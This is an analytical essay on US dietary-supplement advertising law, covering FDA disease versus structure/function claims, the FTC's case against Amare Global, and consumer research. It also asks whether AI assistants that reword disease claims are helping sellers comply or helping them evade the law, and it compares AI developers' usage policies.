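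Interpreting an advertisement without a consumer test saves the FTC time and money in obvious cases. In closer ones, officials who read advertisements for a living may misjudge whether most buyers would see an implication. FTC staff accept that consumer tests can be valuable evidence, and a seller who disagrees with the agency's reading can commission one.

### Four combinations of claim and evidence

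The FDA looks for disease claims, while the FTC looks for deception and missing evidence, so a company can satisfy one agency and still face action from the other.

| | Structure/function claim | Disease claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence supports the message** | "Calcium builds strong bones" | "Psyllium lowers high cholesterol" |
| **Evidence does not support the message** | A supplement that makes children grow taller | "Cures arthritis" on turmeric capsules |

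The calcium claim is fine with both agencies if a serving contains a useful amount of calcium. If the product contained only a trace, the claim would still be true of calcium but would mislead people about the product.

Psyllium is a plant fibre that modestly lowers LDL cholesterol in trials. A seller with good evidence that it "lowers cholesterol" might satisfy the FTC, but the FDA treats that wording as a disease claim, so the product would be an unapproved drug. If the product qualifies, the seller could instead use the FDA's authorised health claim about soluble fibre and the risk of heart disease.

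The FTC has brought a real case over a height supplement. According to EIN Presswire's *FTC Approves Final Order Against TruHeight for Deceptive and Unsubstantiated Advertising*, the FTC alleged in April 2026 that TruHeight had no reliable evidence that its products boost growth in children and teenagers. It also alleged that employees and vendors had written some of the reviews. TruHeight and its two principals settled for $750,000, with the rest of a $4 million judgment suspended because they could not pay it. Growing is a normal function of a child's body, so the basic claim probably isn't a disease claim, but the FTC still challenged it for lack of evidence.

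"Cures arthritis" fails both tests if the seller has no good trial. Even if the seller replaces it with "supports joint comfort", which seems to belong in the left-hand column, the rest of the "Arthrimeric" page still conveys that the capsules treat arthritis. The seller therefore needs evidence that they treat arthritis as well as evidence that they support joint comfort.

### Amare and the gut-brain axis

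The FTC's case against Amare Global involves much of the same kind of wording. Amare calls itself a "Mental Wellness Company" and sells powders such as Happy Juice for adults and Kids Mood+ for children. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed on 2 June in a federal court in California, alleges that Amare and three individuals deceptively claimed that the products treat depression, anxiety and ADHD. The defendants include Shawn Talbott, Amare's chief science officer until October 2024. The FTC says its commissioners voted 2-0 to authorise the suit. The details below are allegations, and both of the agency's main court filings contain redactions.

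Much of the advertising described how the products supposedly work. Amare said they act on the "gut-brain axis", the connections between the digestive system and the brain. On its website, the company claimed that Happy Juice increases the body's production of serotonin, dopamine and GABA, three chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. It also said that Kids Mood+ normalises serotonin and dopamine activity and supports healthy levels of cortisol, a stress hormone.

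None of those statements names a disease, but the FTC alleges that the company also linked them to diseases. At an event in 2018, Talbott showed a scale of mental wellness from 1 to 10, with depression, anxiety, ADHD and Alzheimer's at one end under "disease status" and "optimized" at the other. He told the audience that Amare would help them move towards "optimized" wherever they started. This implied a treatment for depression without saying so, because moving from depression towards "optimized" means getting better. He then showed a slide of Prozac and two other antidepressants and said people needed something that addressed what was out of balance.

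The agency's evidence against the mechanism comes mainly from an expert, the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Drew Kiraly. FTC's *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion for an Order to Show Cause* (2026) cites his view that serotonin and dopamine made outside the brain do not cross into it. Raising them in the gut would therefore not raise them in the brain. He also found that no cortisol-lowering treatment has proved effective for any psychiatric condition. This evidence undermines the simple account Amare gave its customers, though it does not rule out every way the gut might affect mood.

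One of Amare's sellers wrote that the gut makes about 90% of the body's serotonin. The figure is roughly right, but a reader will probably take it to mean that a gut supplement can fix a serotonin shortage in the brain. A seller can use a true statement about the body to imply an unsupported treatment claim, and checking only whether the statement is true would miss the implied claim.

The FTC also alleges that the company's trials were weak. The Kids Mood+ study followed ten children for a month without a placebo, and everyone involved knew what the children were taking. Its authors were Talbott, three members of an Amare advisory board and a former Amare seller. The agency says no studies of Happy Juice exist. It also says that when a seller asked where the product's statistics came from, a customer service agent replied that she was "not sure".

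### What sellers did with the company's claims

Amare's distributors, whom it calls brand partners, earn commissions and make almost all of its sales. The FTC alleges that they repeated the company's claims on social media and often made them stronger.

In December 2019, Talbott said on television that the saffron extract in Kids Mood+ could help with depression in teenagers as well as Prozac does. Three years later, a seller extended the claim from the ingredient to the whole product, saying that Kids Mood+ had gone "head-to-head with Prozac" in clinical trials.

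Several other sellers said that Happy Juice reduced negative mood by 105%, which is hard to interpret because an ordinary score cannot fall by more than 100%. One posted a message from a customer who was "off my Zoloft", an antidepressant. Another said she no longer needed medication for suicidal thoughts. Such statements could cause serious harm if they led anyone to stop taking a medicine they needed, although the agency does not identify such a case in these filings.

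Some posts used milder words. The FTC quotes a company claim that FundaMentals, another Amare product, led to 45% lower tension, 55% lower depression and 54% lower anger. A screenshot in the FTC complaint shows an August 2024 post in which a seller promoting Happy Juice listed the same figures for tension and anger, but with "55% lower sadness". In the same post, she said goodbye to her Zoloft, an antidepressant, so the milder word made little difference to readers.

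The sellers' posts also provide limited evidence of how people understood Amare's advertising. When sellers explained the products in their own words, many wrote about depression, anxiety and ADHD. But they had a financial reason to exaggerate and had also seen explicit disease claims from Talbott, so we can't tell what they would have concluded from the milder wording alone.

The FTC holds Amare responsible for the posts because it treats the sellers as the company's agents. Amare trained them, supplied marketing materials and gave each one a personal page on its website, where customers placed orders. The agency also alleges that many deceptive posts stayed online for months or years, and that Amare's conventions featured some of the people who wrote them. In a separate count, the FTC argues that supplying sellers with deceptive materials is itself a deceptive practice. A company that carefully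 rewrites its own website can therefore still be liable for what its affiliates write.

### The allegation about "code words"

The part of the case closest to AI rewording concerns what the FTC calls "code words". Amare's product sheets from May 2024 said Happy Juice "supports mood and motivation" and Kids Mood+ "supports better mood and stress resilience". The agency alleges that such words create the net impression that the products treat depression.

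The FTC also alleges that the company taught sellers to write this way. One seller told an undercover investigator that they could not use medical terms online, so "you just have to find different words around it". Talbott called the practice "word play" in a video about making supplement claims. The FTC says that words such as "sadness", "anxiousness" and "focus" also stood in for the three conditions.

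Amare might have a reasonable defence for some of these phrases. FDA has treated "supports mood" as a structure/function claim, and people without a disorder also feel sad or lose focus. If the agency argued that these words always imply a disease, companies could say very little about mood.

But the agency's argument also relies on context. Amare and its sellers used the milder words alongside comparisons with Prozac, stories about stopping medication and hashtags such as "#kidsanxiety". Someone who had seen that material would have good reason to take "supports mood" as a reference to depression. The explicit claims are so prominent that the court could decide against Amare without ruling on whether the product sheets alone would be deceptive.

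The FTC also argues from intent. It alleges that the defendants knew some claims were unsubstantiated and tried to leave the same overall impression with other words. It cites its own decision in *Telebrands* (2005) for the principle that an intention to convey a claim is powerful evidence that consumers received it. Deception does not require intent, but intent can help settle what an ambiguous phrase means. If the turmeric seller asked an AI assistant for wording that "still tells people it cures arthritis, without saying so", a saved copy of that request could therefore be damaging evidence. A request to describe only what a trial had shown might help the seller, though it would not excuse a misleading page.

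### The contempt motion

Talbott was already under a court order. The FTC had sued him over two earlier supplements, CortiSlim and CortiStress, which he allegedly promoted for weight loss and for preventing serious illnesses, according to National Law Review's *FTC Announces Contempt Motion Against Dietary Supplement Provider* (2026). A 2005 settlement prohibits him, and anyone working in concert with him, from making health claims without reliable scientific evidence. It covers both express and implied claims, including those made through endorsements and product names.

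On 11 June 2026, the FTC asked the court to order Talbott, Amare, Amare's founder Hiep Tran and its founding brand partner Patrick Hintze to explain why they should not be held in contempt. The agency has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that they violated the earlier order. It is seeking everything consumers paid for the products in question, but the public version of the motion omits the total.

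The motion gave 13 July 2026 as the hearing date. No ruling on the motion or the complaint appears to have been reported since, though the docket may contain orders that received no coverage. Granting the motion would only require the defendants to answer. The court would not yet have found anyone in contempt or decided what "supports mood" conveys.

### Do readers notice the difference?

Research gives little reason to expect that buyers can tell "supports" from "treats", or that the disclaimer corrects those who can't, yet the rules for supplements work best if both are true.

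Williams (2005), in *Consumer Understanding and Use of Health Claims for Foods*, reviewed studies from several countries and found that most consumers do not clearly distinguish structure/function claims from health claims. The review covered food, and health claims are about reducing the risk of disease rather than treating it, but consumers may well confuse the same two categories on supplement labels. France and Bone (2005) studied supplement labels directly in *Policy Makers' Paradigms and Evidence from Consumer Interpretations of Dietary Supplement Labels* and found that consumers often did not interpret them as policymakers had assumed.

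Other researchers have tested the disclaimer. Mason, Scammon and Fang found that it did little to change what people thought of a product, while specific warnings had more effect (*The Impact of Warnings, Disclaimers, and Product Experience on Consumers' Perceptions of Dietary Supplements*, 2007). Dodge and Kaufman also found that disclaimers had little effect on how safe or effective people thought supplements were (*What Makes Consumers Think Dietary Supplements Are Safe and Effective?*, 2007). Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that the mandatory disclaimers do not reliably tell consumers what they are meant to (*Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*, 2015).

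The disclaimer may fail because some people don't read it and others may take it as a legal formality, since it appears on so many products. It also says that FDA has not evaluated the claim, which is different from saying that the evidence is poor. Adding it to the "Arthrimeric" page is unlikely to change many visitors' minds about what the capsules are for.

These studies are a less reliable guide to the turmeric page as a whole, because they are mostly about labels, and a visitor to an online shop also sees reviews, pictures and search results. The studies also predate AI-written copy, and they do not show that every structure/function claim makes people think of a disease. Someone who reads "helps maintain knee flexibility" on a page with no other hint of arthritis might understand it much as the seller intends.

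### How often labels cross the line

Prohibited claims were common long before sellers had AI assistants. *Internet Marketing of Herbal Products* (Morris and Avorn, 2003) examined websites that appeared in searches for eight popular herbs. Of the retail sites with health claims, 55% had claims that a product could treat, prevent, diagnose or cure a specific disease.

The best-known government count of disease claims on supplement labels is *Dietary Supplements: Structure/Function Claims Fail To Meet Federal Requirements* (2012), by the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services. Investigators bought 127 supplements sold for weight loss or immune support and found that 20% of the labels made prohibited disease claims and 7% lacked the required disclaimer. The figures are old and cover only two kinds of supplement, so they don't establish a rate for the whole market.

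*Health Claims and Doses of Fish Oil Supplements in the US* (2023), a newer survey, covers claims that are mostly legal in form. Assadourian and colleagues examined the labels of 2,819 fish oil products and found health claims on 2,082 (74%). Of those, 399 used a qualified health claim that FDA had reviewed, and the other 1,683 carried only structure/function claims, such as "promotes heart health".

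A qualified health claim about fish oil must mention heart disease and disclose that the evidence is limited. A seller who instead writes "promotes heart health" does not name the disease and does not have to include that disclosure. The vaguer claim is easier to make and may leave buyers more confident than the evidence justifies.

### Permitted wording in consumer lawsuits

Customers can't enforce the FDA's rules, but they can sue a seller under state consumer-protection laws. Structure/function wording gives the seller some protection in these lawsuits, because states may not impose labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones. Three decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, show how far this protection extends.

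In *Dachauer v. NBTY* (2019), a customer sued over vitamin E supplements, arguing that the claim that they supported cardiovascular health was misleading because they did not prevent heart disease. The court held that federal law blocked this argument. Federal law does not require proof of a disease benefit for a structure/function claim like this one, so California could not require it.

In *Kroessler v. CVS Health* (2020), a customer challenged joint-health claims for glucosamine, pointing to studies suggesting that it did not provide the benefits on the label. The court allowed this kind of challenge because federal law already requires structure/function claims to be truthful and not misleading, so a state court that enforces the same requirement adds nothing to it.

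*Greenberg v. Target* (2021) gives sellers somewhat more freedom. The case concerned a label claim that biotin, a B vitamin, helps support healthy hair and skin. The customer who sued argued that the product was useless to most people because they already get enough biotin from food. The court held that the company could describe the nutrient's general role in the body without showing that the capsules would help the average buyer.

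If the turmeric seller uses "supports joint comfort" as a genuine structure/function claim, a California customer probably can't win just by showing that the capsules don't treat arthritis, but she may still win by showing that they do nothing for joint comfort. The "Arthrimeric" page is harder to defend because a seller must comply with federal law before relying on it for protection.

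## Compliance help or evasion: the arguments

The edited "Arthrimeric" page very probably breaks federal law, but that doesn't show whether the assistant helped the owner make a first, incomplete attempt to comply or helped hide a claim the owner never meant to give up. To tell these apart, we need clear definitions of "compliance", "avoidance" and "evasion".

### Compliance, avoidance and evasion

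The terms "compliance", "avoidance" and "evasion" are most familiar from tax. Tax scholars say that people comply when they follow both the letter and the spirit of the law, evade tax when they break both, and avoid tax when they follow the letter but deliberately defeat the law's purpose. McBarnet (2001), in *When compliance is not the solution but the problem*, calls such avoidance "creative compliance".

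One of her examples concerns a proposed British tax on heating fuel. Some institutions, including student residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company reclaimed the tax on the fuel and sold the residences hot water, which was untaxed, so nobody paid the tax. In another case, employers paid bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance contributions. When the law changed to cover anything traded on a recognised exchange, they paid them in fine wine instead.

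McBarnet stresses that creative compliance is only a claim to have complied until a court tests it. The claim often succeeds because nobody contests it. Even if it fails, people who can point to a legal argument usually escape the penalties and stigma of fraud, a benefit she has called "fraud insurance".

For a supplement seller, the three terms can be defined like this:

- **Compliance:** the page as a whole conveys only what the seller may lawfully claim, and the seller has evidence for it. The "Hillfield Turmeric" page is meant to be an example.
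- **Lawful avoidance:** the seller meets every legal test but chooses a form of claim that escapes a burden. A fish oil company does this if it writes "promotes heart health" to escape the disclosure that comes with a qualified health claim.
- **Evasion:** the page still conveys a forbidden message, and the seller knowingly words it so that the breach is harder to notice.

An owner who honestly believes that a new headline has fixed the page fits none of these definitions of evasion. The page still breaks the rule, but the owner has made a mistake. Buell likewise argues in *Good Faith and Law Evasion* that the law does better to ask about a person's state of mind, because narrow rules leave room for evasion and broad standards catch people who don't deserve punishment.

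The wine scheme worked because the law listed what counted as pay, and wine was not on the list. FDA's rule, by contrast, covers implied claims and takes context into account, so it still applies when a seller rewords a claim but keeps the disease message. Much supplement advertising that seems to avoid the rule through careful wording therefore violates it.

### The argument that rewording is evasion

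The argument has four premises:

1. The law forbids a message, not a vocabulary.
2. The rewrite keeps the message.
3. Keeping a forbidden message while making it harder to detect is evasion.
4. Anyone who knowingly supplies the skill to do this shares responsibility.

A seller could object that FDA does regulate vocabulary, as in its rulings on cholesterol claims, so choosing words that make a claim legal looks like obeying the rule. But FDA accepts such phrases only if the rest of the labelling doesn't point to a disease. It also bans some technical phrases that many buyers wouldn't understand. Because the law forbids both some vocabulary and the disease message, rewording doesn't help a seller whose page still conveys that message.

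Whether a reworded claim still implies a disease treatment depends on the rest of the page. "Supports joint comfort" is a weaker claim than "cures arthritis", and on a plain page a reader might take it as a modest claim about healthy joints. Some visitors also already believe that turmeric treats arthritis, and the seller may have done nothing to encourage that belief. These are good objections to treating all rewording as evasion, but they fail for the "Arthrimeric" page, where the seller chose the name and published Joan's story about her cane.

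The law professor Leo Katz would dispute that rewording a claim is evasion just because the message stays the same. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he rejects the common idea that loopholes exist because lawmakers can't make their words match their purposes. He points out that devout people find ways around religious commandments without thinking that God drafted them badly.

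In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, Katz bases his own explanation on voting. Suppose most legislators prefer a bill to the status quo, an amended version to the original bill, and the status quo to the amended version. This is possible because a different majority can hold each preference. An opponent can then defeat the bill by proposing the amendment, which will pass and cause the amended bill to fail. Katz argues that laws combining several criteria are always open to similar manoeuvres, and that lawyers who exploit them have no more reason to feel bad than a legislator who uses the voting rules skilfully.

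This defends the fish oil company better than it defends the turmeric seller. The formal results in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (Sandroni and Katz, 2023) concern "open schemes" that need no misrepresentation and no violation of the law. An implied disease claim is a violation, and if the capsules don't work, it also misrepresents them. The scheme also isn't very open if it depends on a regulator or software missing what buyers can see. Some scholars reject so much tolerance even for tax. Barker (2009) argues that American judges are too accepting of planning that deliberately creates and exploits ambiguity.

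A different objection is that sellers may not know what the rule requires. *Constructing Compliance* criticises research on creative compliance for assuming that regulators and those they regulate understand the rules in the same way. That criticism applies to supplements, because FDA itself reclassified several phrases between 1998 and 2000. A company that writes "relieves joint discomfort after exercise" may be making a reasonable guess about an unclear case. But a testimonial from a customer who says their arthritis has gone clearly implies that the product treats a disease.

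On shared responsibility, an assistant's developer could answer that the assistant adds almost nothing, because the phrase is already on free lists and the owner decides whether to publish it. That reduces the difference the help makes, but it does not excuse a copywriter who knows that the client wants to keep selling an arthritis cure, and neither does the existence of other copywriters. Responsibility here depends on helping "knowingly", though, and someone who sees only two words of a page may not know what the rest conveys.

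McBarnet's account gives a reason to worry about this help even if each instance is small. She says people engage in creative compliance when they have the motivation and the resources, meaning money or know-how. Supplement sellers already had the motivation, and an AI assistant now gives them some of the know-how at almost no cost.

### The argument that rewording is compliance help

The opposing argument is that Congress lets sellers make structure/function claims without approval, and FDA tells them to remove disease claims. An assistant that replaces a disease claim with a structure/function claim seems to help sellers do both, and small sellers who can't afford a lawyer gain the most.

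But the new claim also needs evidence, and nobody had tested "supports joint comfort" in people without arthritis. A defender could rightly reply that gathering evidence is the seller's job, but the seller may not realise that a milder claim needs its own, and a drafter could easily mention this.

The rewrite also does only part of what FDA asks, because FDA's advisory letters cover a seller's whole website and the assistant dealt with one line. The defender can say that one line is a start. Someone who reads "supports" may be less likely to stop taking a medicine than someone who reads "cures". But the milder headline could also do harm, because it is harder for a regulator to find and less likely to put off sceptical buyers than a promise to cure arthritis. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is larger.

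The most persuasive argument concerns small sellers. *No more chasing squirrels* (Sherman, 2026) reports on a June conference where lawyers, regulators and companies discussed a field with "few bright-line legal rules". If specialists find it difficult, a person selling capsules from home has little chance of working it out alone. FDA publishes a free guide for small businesses, but its examples don't cover every page, and an assistant could apply the guide to the owner's own name, pictures and reviews.

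Explaining the rules would give the owner access to them in a way that a replacement phrase does not. An owner who receives "supports joint comfort" without an explanation learns only that some words are safer than others, and may then use the safer ones to write a worse page. The argument about access therefore supports explanation and whole-page review much more than sentence-level rewriting.

Honest sellers need clear examples from FDA, but dishonest sellers can copy them. McBarnet describes a similar problem in British accounting, where regulators adopted a broad principle that companies should report the substance of their transactions, not just the legal form. Companies demanded guidance on how the principle would apply, and some then treated the examples in that guidance as new rules to get around. An Australian tax review hoped for clarity "without mapping the minefield", but McBarnet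 thought this merely restated the problem. Vendors of supplement tools have similarly turned phrases that FDA accepted in a suitable context into lists of approved words.

### Does the law produce the euphemism?

Many in the supplement industry blame the law for vague claims, arguing that sellers with good evidence about a disease can't state it and so write something vaguer. Two decisions by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, show how far the Constitution's protection of commercial speech supports this argument.

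Two supplement sellers asked FDA to authorise four health claims, including one that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of coronary heart disease. FDA refused because it found no significant scientific agreement that the evidence supported the claims. The sellers sued and lost in the lower court, but won on appeal in the D.C. Circuit's *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Health Claims on Food and Dietary Supplement Labels* (2024), the judges accepted that FDA had a substantial interest in protecting health and preventing confusion, but held that it could have served that interest by requiring disclaimers instead of banning the claims.

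In *Pearson v. Shalala*, FDA argued that health claims without significant scientific agreement were inherently misleading. The judges took this to mean that health claims affected shoppers as if they were buying "while hypnotized", and called the argument "almost frivolous". Life Extension Magazine, a supplement seller's publication, reprinted the passage. FDA asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision "lowers the bar" for scientific support, according to The Tan Sheet's *Pearson v. Shalala "Lowers The Bar" For Health Claims Reliability*.

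*Pearson* led to the qualified health claims that FDA now permits. For example, a company may claim that green tea reduces the risk of breast or prostate cancer if it adds that "there is very little scientific evidence for this claim". FDA had earlier wanted the disclaimer to include that the agency did not agree that green tea may reduce the risk. A federal district court found that this wording effectively cancelled the claim and told FDA to consider alternatives.

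In the second case, *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), the D.C. Circuit instead sided with FDA. Julian Whitaker and others wanted to label saw palmetto, a plant extract, with the claim that it may improve urine flow and reduce urgency in men with a mildly enlarged prostate. FDA refused because the claim was about treating an existing disease, whereas health claims are about reducing the risk of getting one. It also worried that a man whose symptoms improved might put off seeing a doctor and so miss a diagnosis of prostate cancer.

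The judges upheld the refusal, though they considered none of FDA's reasons "a knock-down argument". They found that the statute's definitions of a drug and a health claim overlap, and that FDA's way of separating them was reasonable. Whitaker argued that prevention and treatment can't be sharply distinguished. The judges replied that a distinction isn't absurd just because some cases fall in between, as dawn and dusk do between day and night.

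Whitaker also said that his claim was true and that the First Amendment protected it. The lower court had answered that the claim concerned an unlawful sale. The appeals court thought this answer was circular as worded, since the sale was unlawful only because of the claim. It reasoned instead that what a seller writes about a product is evidence of what the seller intends buyers to use it for, and that the government may use speech as evidence of intent. Whitaker had not disputed that the government can require testing before a company sells a drug.

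If a headline is evidence of the owner's purpose in selling the capsules, using AI to reword only the headline changes the evidence without changing that purpose.

*Whitaker* may now be less secure because the judges relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine that told courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and the plaintiffs suing FDA over 114 rejected health claims now rely on that decision, National Law Review reports. Their lawyer, Jonathan Emord, argued both *Pearson* and *Whitaker*. In a press release from the Alliance for Natural Health USA, he says that FDA may not suppress a health claim unless it has empirical evidence that the claim is false and that no qualification could stop it from misleading people.

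The industry's explanation is convincing for some sellers. A company with a sound trial showing that its extract relieves osteoarthritis pain has useful information for patients, but it can't lawfully put that information on the label without drug approval. A small company that sells a common spice is unlikely to pay for that approval, so it thinks "supports joint comfort" is the closest to the truth it can print.

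But *Pearson* doesn't justify that wording. The judges wanted sellers to give buyers more information by attaching a statement about the strength of the evidence to a disease claim. A seller who writes "supports joint comfort" gives them less, leaving out both the disease and the quality of the trial. Neither decision gives a company the right to advertise an unapproved treatment. The industry's explanation also doesn't cover a seller with no evidence, who would be deceiving people even if Congress repealed the ban on disease claims.

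### Does the permitted category already mislead?

Consumer and medical critics think the law allows too much. Pharmacy Times' *FDA May Relax Dietary Supplement Warning Label Rules* argues that rigorous trials often don't verify the broad claims sellers make, so buyers depend heavily on the label. It cites Pieter Cohen, a physician at Harvard Medical School, who warns that people may overlook the DSHEA disclaimer if FDA lets companies print it less often.

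Critics also doubt the disclaimer remedy in *Pearson*. When FDA later refused to allow some health claims even with a disclaimer, the legal director of the Center for Science in the Public Interest praised the agency for prohibiting disclaimers that "confuse, rather than inform, consumers". Research on how people read supplement labels mostly supports the critics.

The government does not seem eager to tighten the rules. AP's *Dietary supplement makers push the FDA to allow peptides* (2026) reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has vowed to "end the war at FDA" on supplements and other wellness products. At a March public meeting on new ingredients, FDA's top food official spoke of "cutting red tape", while CSPI's Jensen Jose urged the agency to make the existing market safer first.

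If the critics are right, an AI assistant that writes polished structure/function claims may add to the confusion even when every page is legal. Some readers with bad knees would buy "Hillfield Turmeric" because of its claim about flexibility. But Congress permits that claim and a trial supports it, so accusing the seller of fraud would be harsh, and the critics' arguments mainly support changing the law.

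The two views differ on a seller who has a good trial in arthritis patients and writes "supports joint comfort", expecting patients to understand. Someone who blames the law will see ordinary marketing under a bad rule, because the buyer ends up believing something roughly true. A critic will reply that a competitor uses the same phrase with no trial, and buyers can't tell the two apart. The critic has the stronger argument as far as buyers are concerned, because a euphemism that hides the disease also hides the evidence, which protects the competitor at least as much as the honest seller.

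If a company knowingly leads people to believe that its capsules treat arthritis, and knows it has no reason to think they do, both sides should agree that "fraud" is a fair word for this, whichever verb the company uses.

### Is misleading better than lying?

The owner of the "Arthrimeric" page might feel that the new version is at least more honest, since the false sentence is gone. Many people share the intuition that misleading is better than lying. In an example that philosophers often discuss, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows that he has since died. Saying "He's fine" would be a lie. Many people think the doctor should instead say "I saw him yesterday and he was fine," which is true but leaves her with the same false belief. Katz admits that he too feels better when he misleads than when he lies.

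Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that the preference for misleading over lying is a mistake because, all else being equal, deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them. She allows for exceptions in special contexts, such as the witness box, according to *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, a Times Higher Education review of her book. A plausible reason is that a lawyer can question a witness further, while a visitor to a web page has nobody to question.

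Some philosophers think misleading is usually worse than lying. *Better Lie!* argues that a misleader exploits more of the listener's trust and willingness to cooperate than a liar does, because the listener has to work out what the words imply as well as accept what they state. This argument fits the turmeric page rather well, since visitors have to connect Joan's cane, the red knee and the line about joint comfort themselves.

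Berstler defends the ordinary view in *What's the Good of Language?* She argues that words have stable meanings because speakers follow a convention of truthfulness, which benefits everyone. In her view, liars treat other speakers unfairly by breaking this convention, while misleaders still follow it. Viebahn replies that some lies are not unfair in this way, and that fairness is not the only moral difference between lying and misleading.

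Even if Berstler is right and the owner has avoided one kind of unfairness, the owner may still have done the visitor the same harm. The visitor may pay for capsules that don't work, or put off seeing a doctor, for the same reason as before. The debate also holds other things equal, but here they differ. A milder headline may leave some readers with more doubt, which is better for them, but it may also stay online longer because it is harder to detect. US advertising law is closer to Saul's position, since the FTC asks for evidence behind implied claims as well as express ones.

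### What carries over from the lawyer's duty

Lawyers have long had to separate advice about the law from help in breaking it. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(d), a template for state rules, forbids a lawyer to counsel or assist a client in conduct "that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent". It allows the lawyer to discuss the legal consequences of any course of action and to help the client make a good-faith effort to find out what the law means or whether it is valid.

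The comments on Minnesota's version draw a "critical distinction" between analysing questionable conduct and recommending how to commit a crime or fraud with impunity. A lawyer whose client is already doing wrong must not draft documents the lawyer knows are fraudulent or suggest how to conceal the wrongdoing.

Much of this also applies to anyone who drafts supplement copy. Explaining why FDA would object to Joan's testimonial is analysis, even if the owner ignores the explanation. Writing ten new headlines so that one of them gets a known arthritis claim past a platform's checker is closer to concealment. Whitaker's lawyer, by contrast, helped his client test the law openly by submitting the disputed claim to FDA in plain words and challenging the refusal in court.

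Other parts of the rule don't fit AI assistants well. It doesn't bind copywriters or AI systems, and it assumes the lawyer can ask questions, read the whole file and withdraw. An assistant that sees only two words has much less information. If it had to know about a fraud before it held back, it would rarely hold back, and most owners with a bad page are probably careless rather than fraudulent.

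The comparison with lawyers also doesn't support refusing to draft structure/function claims in general. Lawyers routinely help clients arrange their affairs to legal advantage, and Rule 1.2(d) doesn't forbid that. Under that rule, a lawyer could help the fish oil company write "promotes heart health".

### Three tests for telling them apart

Three questions about a rewrite follow from these arguments: does it change the message, would customers still buy the product if the evidence were stated plainly, and does the drafter know what the rewrite is for? The table applies them to five cases. The saw palmetto seller is hypothetical and has good evidence. The biotin case assumes that the customer in *Greenberg v. Target* was right that most people get enough biotin from food.

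| Case | Does the message change? | Would the sale survive a plain statement of the evidence? | Does the drafter know the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arthrimeric" with a new headline, for an owner who thinks that is enough | No | Not to buyers who expect a cure | No |
| The same page, for an owner who asks for wording that hides the cure claim from FDA | No | Not to buyers who expect a cure | Yes, and it is unlawful |
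| "Hillfield Turmeric" | Yes | Probably, to walkers who want to stay flexible | Yes, and it is lawful |
| "Supports prostate health" on a page that still presents saw palmetto as a treatment for an enlarged prostate | No | Yes | Yes, and it is unlawful |
| Biotin that "helps support healthy hair and skin" | There was no disease message to change | Not to most buyers | Yes, and it is lawful |

The saw palmetto seller fails the test about the message, so FDA would treat the product as an unapproved drug, but passes the test about the evidence, so buyers would get what they thought they were paying for. This looks like the best case for leniency, but only if the evidence is good, and the seller is the one who decides that. Congress required approval for drugs partly because sellers are poor judges of their own products, so a drafter should be slow to accept the seller's word.

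The biotin claim presents the opposite conflict. It is lawful in form and suggests no disease, but most buyers would probably not buy the supplement if the label explained that they already get enough biotin from food. Much ordinary advertising would fail the same test, so the test is too strict to define evasion, but it can help show whether a claim depends on buyers not knowing something.

Asking what the drafter knew distinguishes the two "Arthrimeric" owners, whose pages are identical. This is the right question for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't help a visitor with arthritis, who sees the same name and testimonial on both pages. If it were the only test, a drafter could also avoid blame by never asking the owner. A request to make "cures arthritis" legal shows that the owner has been selling the capsules as an arthritis cure, but not whether the owner now wants to stop doing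 so or hide it.

When the answers conflict, the page's message should come first in deciding whether to publish, because the law depends on it and someone can check it by covering the headline and reading the rest. The drafter may never learn the owner's motive, but a short note asking what else is on the page and what the evidence shows often reveals whether the owner wants to drop the disease claim or keep it.

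## What AI developers' rules say and how an assistant can respond

AI developers could require their assistants to ask what else is on the page where a supplement claim will appear. Their rules for users are much more general. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all forbid people to use their models for deception, but their usage policies don't mention structure/function claims, so a supplement seller has to work out which general rule applies.

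### What users may ask a model to write

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and for "illicit activities, goods, or services". They also ban exploiting people's vulnerabilities. A seller who implies that capsules treat arthritis, knowing that they don't work, clearly breaks these rules. If a good trial supports the claim, the seller may not be deceiving anyone, but a disease claim would still make the capsules an unapproved drug. Selling them is arguably an "illicit activity", though few shop owners would realise that the phrase could apply to their headline.

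Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy bars users from violating any applicable law or regulation, spreading misleading health information, helping to sell "fraudulent or deceptive products" and getting around "the guardrails or terms of other platforms". It excludes no industry as such, so supplement companies may use Claude for marketing if they follow these rules.

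Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, revised in December 2024, bans illegal activity and fraud in general terms. It also bans misleading claims about harmful health practices made "in order to deceive". A site owner who thinks a new headline has fixed the page isn't trying to deceive anyone, so that clause may not apply, even though the page still misleads visitors.

The table gives one reading of how these rules apply to a page that implies a disease treatment.

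| Kind of rule | Whose policy has it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception or fraud | All three | An arthritis message the seller knows to be false | A true disease claim, or an honest mistake |
| No breaking the law | Anthropic and Google; OpenAI as "illicit activities" | Any disease claim, even a true one | Borderline phrases, such as joint discomfort after exercise |
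| No misleading health information | Anthropic; Google for harmful practices and intent to deceive | An unproven arthritis message | A disease claim with good evidence |
| No getting round other platforms' rules | Anthropic, explicitly | Wording meant to slip a banned claim past an advertising filter | Rewording a lawful claim that a filter wrongly rejected |

The bans on deception work much like the FTC's test, and the bans on illegality bring in FDA's, so a developer needs both.

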